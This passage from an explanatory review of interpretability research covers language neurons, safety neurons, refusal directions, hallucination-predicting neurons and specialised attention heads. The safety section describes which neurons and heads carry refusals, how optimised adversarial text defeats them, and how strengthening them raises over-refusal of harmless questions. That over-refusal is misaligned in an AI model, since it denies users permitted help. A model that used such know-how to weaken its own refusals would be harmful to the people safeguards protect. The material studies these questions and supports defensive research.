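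They also selected neurons with a second method, which ranks neurons by how often they exceed the 90th percentile of activations on text in the language. The two methods found largely different neurons. Only the entropy method requires a neuron to be less active in other languages, so a neuron that is very active in every language could rank high on the second method. Holding the entropy method's Chinese neurons at their average activation reduced Llama 3.1's exact matches on XQuAD from 56% to 10%. Doing the same with the second method's Chinese neurons raised exact matches to 61%. Claims about what "the Chinese neurons" do therefore depend heavily on how the neurons were chosen.

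Gurgurov and colleagues did get gains on the same two tasks, and on translation and Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. They credit this partly to adding to the activations rather than replacing them, and partly to testing more languages and not training the models on the tasks first. The lack of training may matter most, because a model that hasn't been trained on a task can lose points by answering in the wrong language or format, and steering could fix that without improving its understanding. The gains were more consistent in translation and question answering, where the model writes text, than in XNLI and Belebele, where it picks an option.

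Rahmanisa and colleagues found small effects as well. Strengthening the neurons for the question's language raised average scores on a test of regional knowledge by 0.16 to 1.02 percentage points in six models, and hardly changed scores on one of two common-sense tests. Strengthening the neurons for a different language lowered average accuracy on the other common-sense test, XWinograd, by 3.4 to 7.2 points.

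### Why zero may not mean off

Setting a neuron's activation to zero stops it from adding anything to the residual stream, but zero may not be its normal value on text in other languages. The activation function in Llama 3.1 gives small negative outputs, down to about −0.28, for negative inputs. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the outputs are positive. Setting an activation to zero therefore usually raises it.

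Setting a neuron to zero can be a misleading way to turn it off. Rahmanisa and colleagues set the English neurons of a small Gemma 2 model to zero while it completed Indonesian sentences. English answers became more likely relative to Indonesian ones for every sentence tested, the opposite of what should happen if zero meant off. When the researchers set the same neurons to a low value, the 10th percentile of their activations, English answers became relatively more likely in fewer than 10% of cases. This is what one would expect if the neurons' activations are normally below zero on Indonesian text, so that setting them to zero partly turns them on.

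Mondal and colleagues argue that setting neurons to zero is a poor way to deactivate them because it hardly affected performance on their tasks, whereas setting them to the 10th percentile clearly did. Their results only partly support this. With the neurons their own method identified, the 10th percentile reduced Mistral Nemo's exact matches on XQuAD to 0% in all three languages, while zero lowered them by at most five points. But with the neurons the entropy method identified, zero lowered exact matches by 9 to 33 points, depending on the model and language.

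On XNLI, zeroing the entropy method's neurons never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points. A model only has to choose a label on XNLI, whereas on XQuAD it has to give an answer in the right words, so the contrast in results again suggests that these neurons matter more for writing a language than for understanding it. This distinction also explains how perplexity can rise sharply after an ablation while accuracy on some tasks barely changes. For example, a model can get worse at predicting the next Hindi word and still identify whether two Hindi sentences contradict each other.

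### Choosing neurons by relevance

A neuron can respond to a language without being needed for it, like neuron A in the toy example of "le" and "the". *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore defines language neurons by necessity, so removing a language's neurons has to harm the model's performance in that language more than in others.

To find candidates, they start from the model's output score and work backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it so that the total stays the same. This gives each neuron a relevance for each text. For each language, they then calculate the kurtosis of a neuron's relevance values,

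kurtosis = average of (relevance − mean)⁴ / (standard deviation)⁴

and select neurons with a high value for one language and low values for the others. Kurtosis is high when a few values are extreme. If a neuron has relevance 1 on one text in 100 and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 98, but if it has relevance 1 on half of the texts, its kurtosis is 1. The method therefore favours neurons that matter a great deal for a few Vietnamese texts over neurons that matter moderately for all of them, which is an odd way to look for a neuron that handles Vietnamese in general.

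The test that follows doesn't depend on this choice. Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and gave it multiple-choice questions with four options, on which guessing scores 25%:

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Entropy method, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| Entropy method, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
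| Entropy method, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, as a control for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The neurons from the entropy method hardly matter for these questions. The CRANE neurons matter more, but only the Vietnamese set clearly meets Le and Li's definition. Removing the English set lowers the English score by 11.0 points and the Vietnamese score by 9.1, although the Vietnamese score had less room to fall because it started only 12 points above guessing. Removing the Chinese set lowers the Chinese score less than it lowers the other two, and less than removing random neurons does. Le and Li nevertheless conclude that CRANE isolates language-specific neurons more precisely than selecting them by activity does.

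The Chinese neurons seemed more specific to Chinese when the model was tested on writing free answers, which GPT-4o rated. Removing them lowered the ratings by 38% for Chinese, compared with 20% for English and 18% for Vietnamese. But the intact model scored only between 1.9 and 3.2 out of 10, which left little room for differences. Removing the entropy method's Chinese neurons raised the rating for Chinese here, whereas Tang and colleagues had found a large drop in a model ten times the size. It isn't clear why the results differ.

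### English neurons below zero

The entropy method counts only whether an activation is positive. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of tokens in every language except English, where it is active on 5%. It separates English from the other languages very well, but its entropy is 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.95, so the method would not select it. This may partly explain why Tang and colleagues found few English neurons, and why Gurgurov and colleagues found only 61 in Llama-3.1-8B.

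*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* instead compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each language. For every pair of languages, the method measures the overlapping area of the two distributions, which is 0 if they share no values and 1 if they are identical. It then splits the seven languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group and keeps the 1% of neurons with the least overlap. To ablate a neuron, the researchers replaced its activation with its average on the other languages, which avoids the problem with setting it to zero.

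In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the new English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3. Ablating the English neurons from earlier methods had no measurable effect. In the models tested, between 63% and 72% of the new English neurons have a *negative* average activation on English. Moving random neurons in the same layers just as far from their usual values, relative to each neuron's normal variation, changed the loss only about 1% as much, so the size of the shift alone does not explain the damage.

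Steering text from other languages into English worked 96% of the time with the positive-average neurons and 71% with the negative-average ones. For steering the model out of English, the rates were 15% and 75%. The few English neurons that the entropy method finds were excellent for switching into English but almost useless for switching out of it.

The method found very few neurons that respond to Chinese alone. Of the neurons it linked to Chinese, 93.3% also belong to at least one other language, and 57.6% belong to Chinese and Japanese together, which share many written characters. Ablating the small set for Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01, while ablating the 232 neurons shared with Japanese raised it by 1.24 and raised the loss on Japanese by 0.92. These figures, like those from the entropy method, depend on the choice of languages. Without Japanese, many of the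 same neurons would have counted as purely Chinese.

This search also provides the best evidence that language neurons affect understanding. On Belebele, ablating a language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy in that language by 4.9 percentage points on average and left the others essentially unchanged. The model scored 47% before the ablation and guessing scores 25%, so it lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Ablating neurons found by the entropy method lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in the same test, more than Le and Li's results would suggest, perhaps because the model and the way of switching neurons off were different. On school mathematics problems, ablating the neurons found by the new search lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

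### Script and culture

The overlap between Chinese and Japanese suggests that some of these neurons may respond to writing systems rather than languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) by converting sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters, which changes the script but not the words. They applied the entropy method to both versions. To compare two sets of neurons, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 100 neurons with 40 in common have an overlap of 40/160, or 0.25.

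In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons for a language in its original script and in Latin letters typically overlapped by less than 0.3. The neurons for Hindi in Latin letters also had almost no overlap with the English ones. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the grammar but keeps the script, changed the set of neurons much less, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. The same pattern held in larger models that could translate romanised text well, so poor understanding of Hindi in Latin letters cannot be the only cause. Verma and colleagues also found the pattern in features from sparse autoencoders.

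Script can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues found thousands of neurons each for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. The neurons may respond to common words and parts of words, which differ between languages with the same script and which shuffling leaves intact. Changing the script also changes the tokens the model receives, so the experiment can't separate a response to letters from a response to particular tokens. Either way, a neuron that responds to how Hindi looks is not a neuron for Hindi in the sense that the Halle Berry cell was a neuron for her, because that cell fired to both her photograph and her written name.

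These neurons can still control which language the model produces. Verma and colleagues took the neurons that the method had found only for Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with their average values on English. The model then switched to fluent English. Perplexity fell to 31% of its original value, so someone who looked only at perplexity would think the model had improved.

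Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, applied the entropy method to cultures. They collected texts such as proverbs, poems and statements about values from six cultures, associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or a few cultures. From each culture's set, they subtracted the neurons that the same method had found for its language using Wikipedia text. On average, 56.7% remained, and they called these "pure" culture neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the pure neurons raised perplexity on cultural texts about 76% as much as zeroing the full set did.

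The subtraction can leave language neurons among those counted as purely cultural. Since the method always takes the lowest 1%, a German neuron that narrowly misses the cut on Wikipedia but makes it on the cultural texts counts as purely cultural. Proverbs and slang also use different words from an encyclopedia, so a neuron for informal German would survive the subtraction. A better test would check whether the Danish culture neurons respond to descriptions of Danish customs in English. The evidence also comes only from perplexity, which shows that the neurons help predict such texts but not that the model needs them to understand a custom or answer a question about it.

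### Transfer neurons

The neurons a model needs to understand a language may not be specific to that language. If the early layers convert every language into a shared representation, a neuron that helps with this conversion could do so for both Dutch and Italian, and the entropy method would not identify it.

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for such neurons by what they add to the residual stream. At each layer of LLaMA3-8B, they found the centre of a language's region by averaging the vectors for sentences in that language, and the centre of the shared region by averaging over pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and that language. They then added a single neuron's output to the residual stream and measured whether the result pointed more closely towards the target centre. In layers 1 to 20, they looked for neurons that move a sentence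 towards the shared region, and in layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move it back towards its own language's region. I'll call these input and output transfer neurons, respectively.

The output neurons are more specific to a language. Tezuka and Inoue measured how strongly a neuron's activation depends on whether a sentence is in a given language, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the top 1,000 output neurons, the average was between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the language. For the input neurons, it was between 0.03 and 0.05 in three of the four languages, and 0.16 in Japanese. The sets of input neurons for Dutch and Italian had an overlap of 0.75. Tezuka and Inoue think that many of the language neurons in earlier studies are output transfer neurons, which would explain why those neurons affect a model's output more than its comprehension. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation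 and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) similarly divides the neurons of models that handle both speech and text into "language-representation" and "language-control" neurons.

To find out whether the input neurons are necessary, Tezuka and Inoue set the top 1,000 to zero, about 0.2% of the model's neurons. They scored short factual answers by how many words they shared with the correct ones, and counted only questions on which the model had originally scored above 0.5 out of 1:

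| Language | Original score | Change with input neurons at zero | Change with random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

A small set of neurons matters a great deal for answering questions in Italian and Dutch. But the hypothesis predicts the opposite order of languages, with Japanese and Korean hurt most by removing the neurons that move their sentences towards English. Those sentences start far from English ones in the early layers, whereas Italian and Dutch sentences are already close. The neurons for Italian and Dutch might instead do something that the model needs in any language, including English. Zeroing them while the model answers the same questions in English would help to settle this.

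## Safety neurons

A language model learns French from its ordinary training text, but it learns most of its refusals later. Developers first train it to predict text, then to answer questions, and finally to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Researchers can therefore compare the same model just before and just after it learned to refuse, which is rarely possible for a fact or a language.

### Copying neurons from a safer model

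In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained each model on conversations, then trained a copy of it to prefer the less harmful of two answers. Their training method only multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor. It doesn't change the neuron's input and output vectors, so neuron 500 still matches the same input direction and adds the same output direction after training.

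Both versions then processed the same answers to prompts meant to elicit harm. The researchers gave each neuron a change score:

score = √(average of (activation before − activation after)²)

The average covers all the tokens in the answers. A neuron whose activation differs by 0.3 on one token in nine, and not on the others, scores 0.1. Only 876 neurons in Llama-2 scored higher.

To find out whether the changed neurons matter, they used activation patching, repeated at every step of a long answer. They ran the safety-trained model on the text so far, copied the activations of the chosen neurons into the conversation model, let that model pick the next token, and started again with the longer text. They copied the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. A separate model rated how harmful the answers were, with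 lower scores being safer:

| Model | Conversation model | With 20,000 neurons copied | Safety-trained model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues report that this restores over 90% of the safety. They seem to have divided one final score by the other, since Gemma's −12.6 is 93% of −13.6. But Gemma scored −8.2 before any copying, so the copying closed 81% of the gap. On three other sets of harmful prompts, it closed between 67% and 104% of the gap.

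Copying equally many random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The effect of safety training is therefore concentrated in a minority of neurons, but the control is weaker than it sounds because most neurons barely changed, and copying an activation that is almost the same in both models can't do much. The training method also acted only on feed-forward neurons, so the experiment can't show whether attention heads would contribute to the effect in a model trained in the usual way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often adjust all of a model's weights, and say they don't know how this would affect their result.

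When the researchers converted the output vectors of the top safety neurons into word scores, some neurons promoted words about food, others promoted conjunctions or closing brackets, and none promoted anything related to safety. The neurons therefore don't seem to be detectors of danger either. Five training runs with different random seeds produced lists of top neurons that overlapped by more than 95%, so safety training seems to use neurons that the model already had.

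### The overlap with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with training data that rewarded helpful answers. About 15,000 of the top 20,000 neurons were also among the top 20,000 for safety, whereas two random sets of that size in Llama-2 would share about 1,100. The rankings for reasoning and for extracting information were much less similar to the safety ranking.

Helpfulness and safety require different activations of the shared neurons. When Chen and colleagues copied these activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one, the second model's answers became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect, and both results held in all three models. They offer this as an explanation of the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training.

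The overlap may not rule out neurons dedicated to safety, because the tests for safety and helpfulness may partly measure the same thing, which is how readily a model complies. A model that complies more readily will score higher on helpfulness and lower on safety. Neurons that control how readily it complies would be on both lists, even if each had only that one function.

### Safety neurons in many languages

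Other researchers define safety neurons differently. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), a 2025 method counts only neurons that are active on harmful requests and inactive on harmless ones. Chen and colleagues did not require this. The definition affects where the neurons are found. Chen and colleagues found Llama-2's safety neurons mostly in the deep layers, while *Tripwire* (2026), which fixed the number of neurons at 2,500 in advance, found them mostly around layers 12 to 16 of 32.

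Models refuse less reliably in languages for which they had little safety training. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for units that support refusals in several languages. Their "neurons" are rows and columns of the weight tables in attention layers, not feed-forward units. For each language, they ranked these units by how much the model's output depends on them. They took the top 3% in each layer on harmful prompts and removed any that were also in the top 3% on ordinary prompts. The harmful-prompt and ordinary-prompt lists overlapped by more than 90%. The shared safety neurons for Thai, for example, are those left on both the Thai and English lists. Such shared sets make up less than 0.3% of all units.

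Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, applied a similar subtraction to feed-forward neurons, using ten languages and requests that included images. They found that the safety neurons overlapped moderately between languages and between types of request. Both groups report that models are safer in languages with more safety neurons. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between the number of safety neurons and the share of successful attacks was −0.81 when the harm was mainly in the image and −0.70 when it was mainly in the text.

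That correlation could appear even if no neuron were dedicated to safety. Both lists have a fixed length, so the number of neurons left after the subtraction only measures how much the lists differ. A model that processes harmful and harmless Bengali in much the same way will have few "safety neurons" for Bengali and will also refuse less often in that language.

Both groups also found that refusals can depend on a very small share of a model's units, and that switching off the same number of random units affects refusals far less. Random units are a weak comparison, because the search begins with units that have a large influence on the model. Shi and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that switching off the safety neurons left general abilities about as good as switching off random ones did.

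Training provides a fairer comparison, because random neurons can be trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues trained only the safety neurons, changing less than 0.03% of the model's parameters. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 30.7% to 6.2% for requests in which the image carried most of the harm. Training the same number of random neurons in the same layers worked less well. Zhang and colleagues translated 802 English prompts and their refusals into other languages and trained only the English safety neurons on them, on the theory that the model would then use more of these neurons in other languages. They report that this produced safer answers than the other training methods they tried, with little loss of general ability.

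Changing a neuron can be a good way to teach a model to refuse even if the model's existing refusals don't come from that neuron. Hase and colleagues found something similar when they edited facts.

### Detecting harm and refusing

Whether a request is harmful often depends on how its words combine, but a feed-forward neuron receives only the vector at its own position. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, therefore propose that attention heads compare tokens and detect harm, safety neurons transform and strengthen the resulting signal, and other attention heads turn it into a refusal. Their claim that neurons cannot directly detect which word is harmful is slightly too strong, since a neuron at the position of the word "bomb" can respond to that word. But its response can't reflect whether the rest of the sentence is about a weapon or a bath bomb unless attention has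 already brought in the context.

To find detection heads, Chu and colleagues used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as "bomb" and "model". They chose heads whose attention from the end of the prompt to that word was higher when the word was harmful. To find the neurons and the refusal heads, they computed a refusal direction, d, for each layer:

d = average residual vector in answers to harmful prompts − average residual vector in answers to harmless prompts

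A neuron's score is the projection of its output onto this direction. If ā is its average activation during answers to harmful prompts and v is its output vector, then

score = ā × (v · d)

Suppose d is (2, 0), and a neuron with output vector (1, 3) has an average activation of 0.5. Its score is 0.5 × (1 × 2 + 3 × 0) = 1. A neuron with output vector (0, 3) scores zero however active it is, because its output vector is perpendicular to d. The refusal heads are those whose outputs score highest by the same measure.

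The score has two limitations. It uses a neuron's activation only on harmful prompts, so a neuron that is equally active on every prompt can score as high as one that responds to harm. Because d comes from the answers, it also mixes the decision to refuse with the wording of refusals, such as "I can't".

To test the connection between the two groups of heads, Chu and colleagues copied the detection heads' outputs from harmful prompts into the matching harmless ones. In five of six models, this closed between 39% and 71% of the gap in how strongly the refusal heads wrote to the refusal direction. In LLaMA-3 it closed only 18%, so detection and refusal may be connected less directly in that model. The detection heads are also fairly selective. In Qwen3, their contribution to the refusal direction averaged 0.276 on harmful prompts, 0.082 on harmless prompts designed to look harmful, and 0.019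 on mathematics problems.

The researchers then strengthened each part by scaling its output, doubling that of the top 3% of heads of each type and multiplying that of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. These are the averages over six models when an attacker had added text optimised to prevent a refusal:

| Part strengthened | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.2% |
| Refusal heads | 64.0% |
| Detection heads | 65.8% |
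| Safety neurons | 72.2% |
| Both groups of heads | 75.2% |
| Both groups of heads and the neurons | 85.5% |

Strengthening the neurons alone helped more than strengthening either group of heads, although the amounts of scaling weren't comparable. The gains were smaller when the attack was optimised against the strengthened models, with safe answers rising from about 43% to about 70%. But in LLaMA-3, under a different attack, strengthening the neurons as well as the heads reduced safe answers from 89% to 27%.

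Some of the improvement comes from the models refusing more in general. Five of the six models refused more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Chu and colleagues describe the changes as marginal, but Mistral's increase of nearly 17 percentage points could matter to users who ask innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

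A model that makes up an answer is also complying when it shouldn't. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added by the length of the whole block's output, and averaged this ratio over the answer's tokens. They then trained a classifier on these averages, with the same kind of penalty on its weights that Radford and colleagues had used for sentiment, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

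Fewer than 0.1% of neurons qualified as H-neurons. In Gemma-3-27B, a classifier using them identified false answers to new trivia questions with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a classifier using equally many random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, the figures were 95.9% and 58.2%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception on those questions, where the H-neurons did worse than random ones (43.1% compared with 50.6%). The classifiers also worked on versions of the models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, so the neurons' link to false answers dates from the original training on text.

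Gao and colleagues then scaled the neurons' activations up and down. Compliance generally rose and fell with them, whether the prompt contained a false premise, misleading information, an unjustified objection to a correct answer, or a harmful request. The researchers concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply. This fits the suggestion that safety and helpfulness lie partly on a single scale, though the neurons could instead affect the four behaviours for separate reasons.

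Later studies confirm that such neurons predict errors but disagree about whether they cause them. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models. The chance that a classifier ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one averaged 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others, where guessing gives 0.5. Setting the neurons to zero changed the error rate by a statistically insignificant 0.2 percentage points. But the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerable code, where an error is a wrong label rather than an invented fact. It would be surprising if the same neurons predicted both kinds of error.

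Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, stayed closer to the original experiment and found better transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. Suppressing the nine H-neurons for trivia lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues count this as a small but real causal effect. The drop is surprising if these neurons cause hallucinations, but the scoring treated "I don't know" as incorrect, so a more cautious model would also have scored lower.

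Their most important finding is that the classifier's choice of neurons is unstable. Of 22 H-neurons across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. If two neurons rise and fall together, a classifier with a penalty on its weights gains little from using both, and a small change in the data can determine which one it keeps. When the researchers resampled the training questions, the overlap between the selected sets averaged only 0.45 to 0.69, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The model does carry a signal that predicts errors, but the H-neurons are only one of several possible samples of the neurons that reflect it.

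### A few neurons or one direction

A few neurons may control a model's safety behavior, or thousands may each add a little to one shared direction and searches for safety neurons find only the largest contributors. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues that traced refusal to a single direction in the residual stream.

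Most of the evidence fits both accounts. Copying 20,000 neurons would restore safe behaviour whether each had its own role in safety or together they supplied most of a shared direction. Scaling up the top 1% of neurons by projection would strengthen refusals in either case. Some neurons will always rank in the top 1%, so their share of the total matters more than their rank. If 100 neurons each added 10 units along the refusal direction and 10,000 others each added 1, the top 100 would look exceptional but contribute only 1,000 of the 11,000 units. A shared direction better explains why Chen and colleagues' neurons promote an odd mixture of words, because a neuron can contribute slightly to refusal while mostly doing something else.

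The heads and neurons may do more than write to the refusal direction. Chu and colleagues added that direction to the residual stream of three models while the models answered, which raised the average share of safe answers under attack from 62% to 83%. Strengthening the heads and neurons raised it to 98%. However, adding a different amount of the direction might have worked better.

Li and colleagues looked for safety neurons and directions in ten models that accept images as well as text. For harmful text, they found roughly a hundred safety neurons per model, and including more than a handful of directions added little to the effect on refusal. For harmful images, they found almost no single neurons that mattered consistently, and the effect kept growing as they included dozens of directions. The neuron and direction accounts are therefore compatible for text, where a small group of neurons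 could produce a small group of directions. But the text directions they found had only a small effect on refusal, so there may be more directions than they found. In some models, the text neurons also affected the standard phrases of a refusal more than the decision to refuse, much as some of BERT's "knowledge neurons" affected the choice of words.

Even when a model's refusals depend mostly on a few neurons, it can learn to refuse without them. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes a defence that disables a model's main refusal neurons during further safety training, so the rest of the network has to learn to refuse. It also switches off other neurons at random, to keep refusal from depending on another small group. If training can remove this dependence on a few neurons, then the dependence comes from how developers trained the model and is not necessary for refusal.

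## Attention heads with one job

In Chu and colleagues' account of refusal, neurons sit between two groups of attention heads, one that detects harm and one that produces the refusal. Researchers were looking for specialised heads before anyone proposed knowledge neurons. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) identified three roles among the heads of translation models. Some heads attend to an adjacent word, some to a word in a particular grammatical relation, and some to the rarest words in the sentence.

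A head has more freedom than a neuron, which can only add more or less of one fixed vector. It has read weights, which determine how much attention each position gets, and separate write weights, which determine what it copies from there. If xᵢ is the residual vector at position i, the head's attention from position i to position j depends on

xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ

and the head adds the vector

Aᵢ₁x₁W_OV + Aᵢ₂x₂W_OV + … + Aᵢᵢxᵢ W_OV

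where Aᵢ₁ to Aᵢᵢ are the attention weights. W_QK holds the read weights and W_OV the write weights. In GPT-2 small, each head's output can vary in 64 independent directions. A head's one job is therefore usually a rule, such as "copy the name that came up only once", rather than a concept. A head that follows this rule for Mary will also follow it for anyone else, which makes it quite unlike a grandmother cell.

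### Induction heads

The best-known specialised head continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A later comes up again: A B … A. An induction head makes B more likely to come next, with help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to A and adds information about A to the residual stream. B's vector now records which token came before it.
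2. At the second A, the induction head's read weights match the current token against these records, so the head attends to B.
3. Its write weights copy B's identity to the current position, which raises B's score as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, so researchers can find induction heads by giving a model an input that contains the same string of random tokens twice and checking where each head attends in the second copy.

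Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 models through training. Early on, the difference in loss between the two tokens rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, so perplexity was about a third lower at the 500th token. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Afterwards, a model reading the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* was better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

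Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. One-layer models can't form induction heads, because the previous-token head has to act in an earlier layer, and they showed little in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run these ablations on their largest models, where the evidence was mostly correlational.

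In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that did more than copy. When the model was translating between English, French and German, one head attended to the matching word in an earlier sentence. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on the categories of the two words. With four types of line, it put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. The researchers suggest that all these heads follow a single, more general rule, which is to find something similar earlier in the text and continue in the same way. That is plausible, but "similar" is so flexible that many different behaviours could count as one job.

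### What induction heads are needed for

"In-context learning" can also mean, more narrowly, picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries information about the task. To find the function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average over correct examples of the task, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had found that some but not all of these heads in GPT-J are also induction heads.

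Across 12 models, the heads that scored highest as one type, induction or function-vector, also tended to score fairly high as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top heads of each type while keeping any that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads harmed it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour, and that the damage from removing induction heads grows with a token's position in the text.

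Induction heads are real and useful, but they don't explain most of what people usually mean by in-context learning. A head's job can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found heads that behaved as induction heads early on and later became function-vector heads, but none that changed in the other direction.

Induction heads matter most when the text is repetitive. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them left models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicting artificial token sequences no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance. Other parts of a model also contribute to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered it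 by 2.16, although this compares one head with a whole block of neurons.

### The circuit for "John gave a drink to"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how a group of heads in GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher score than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. The average difference is 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely.

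The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the final scores, and noted which heads changed Mary's lead over John. They then looked for the heads that influenced those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads of seven types:

| Type | Where it acts | Attends to | Effect |
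|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Gives the same signal by a direct match |
| S-inhibition | Last "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
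| Negative name mover | Last "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Last "to" | Varies | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

On average, the three name movers put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of various names through these heads' write weights alone, the same name came out among the top five words over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The induction heads here pass the position of the first "John" to later heads, rather than predicting that "went" will follow "John" again, which is the role they are named for.

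With every head outside the circuit replaced by its average output, the model kept 87% of the lead of "Mary" over "John". If the circuit works by avoiding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt made the model prefer "John" 23% of the time, while adding a third "John" instead had no such effect.

The circuit is incomplete, however. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found differences as large as 3.09, nearly all of Mary's lead. They also left the feed-forward blocks in place throughout, which the model needs to do the task.

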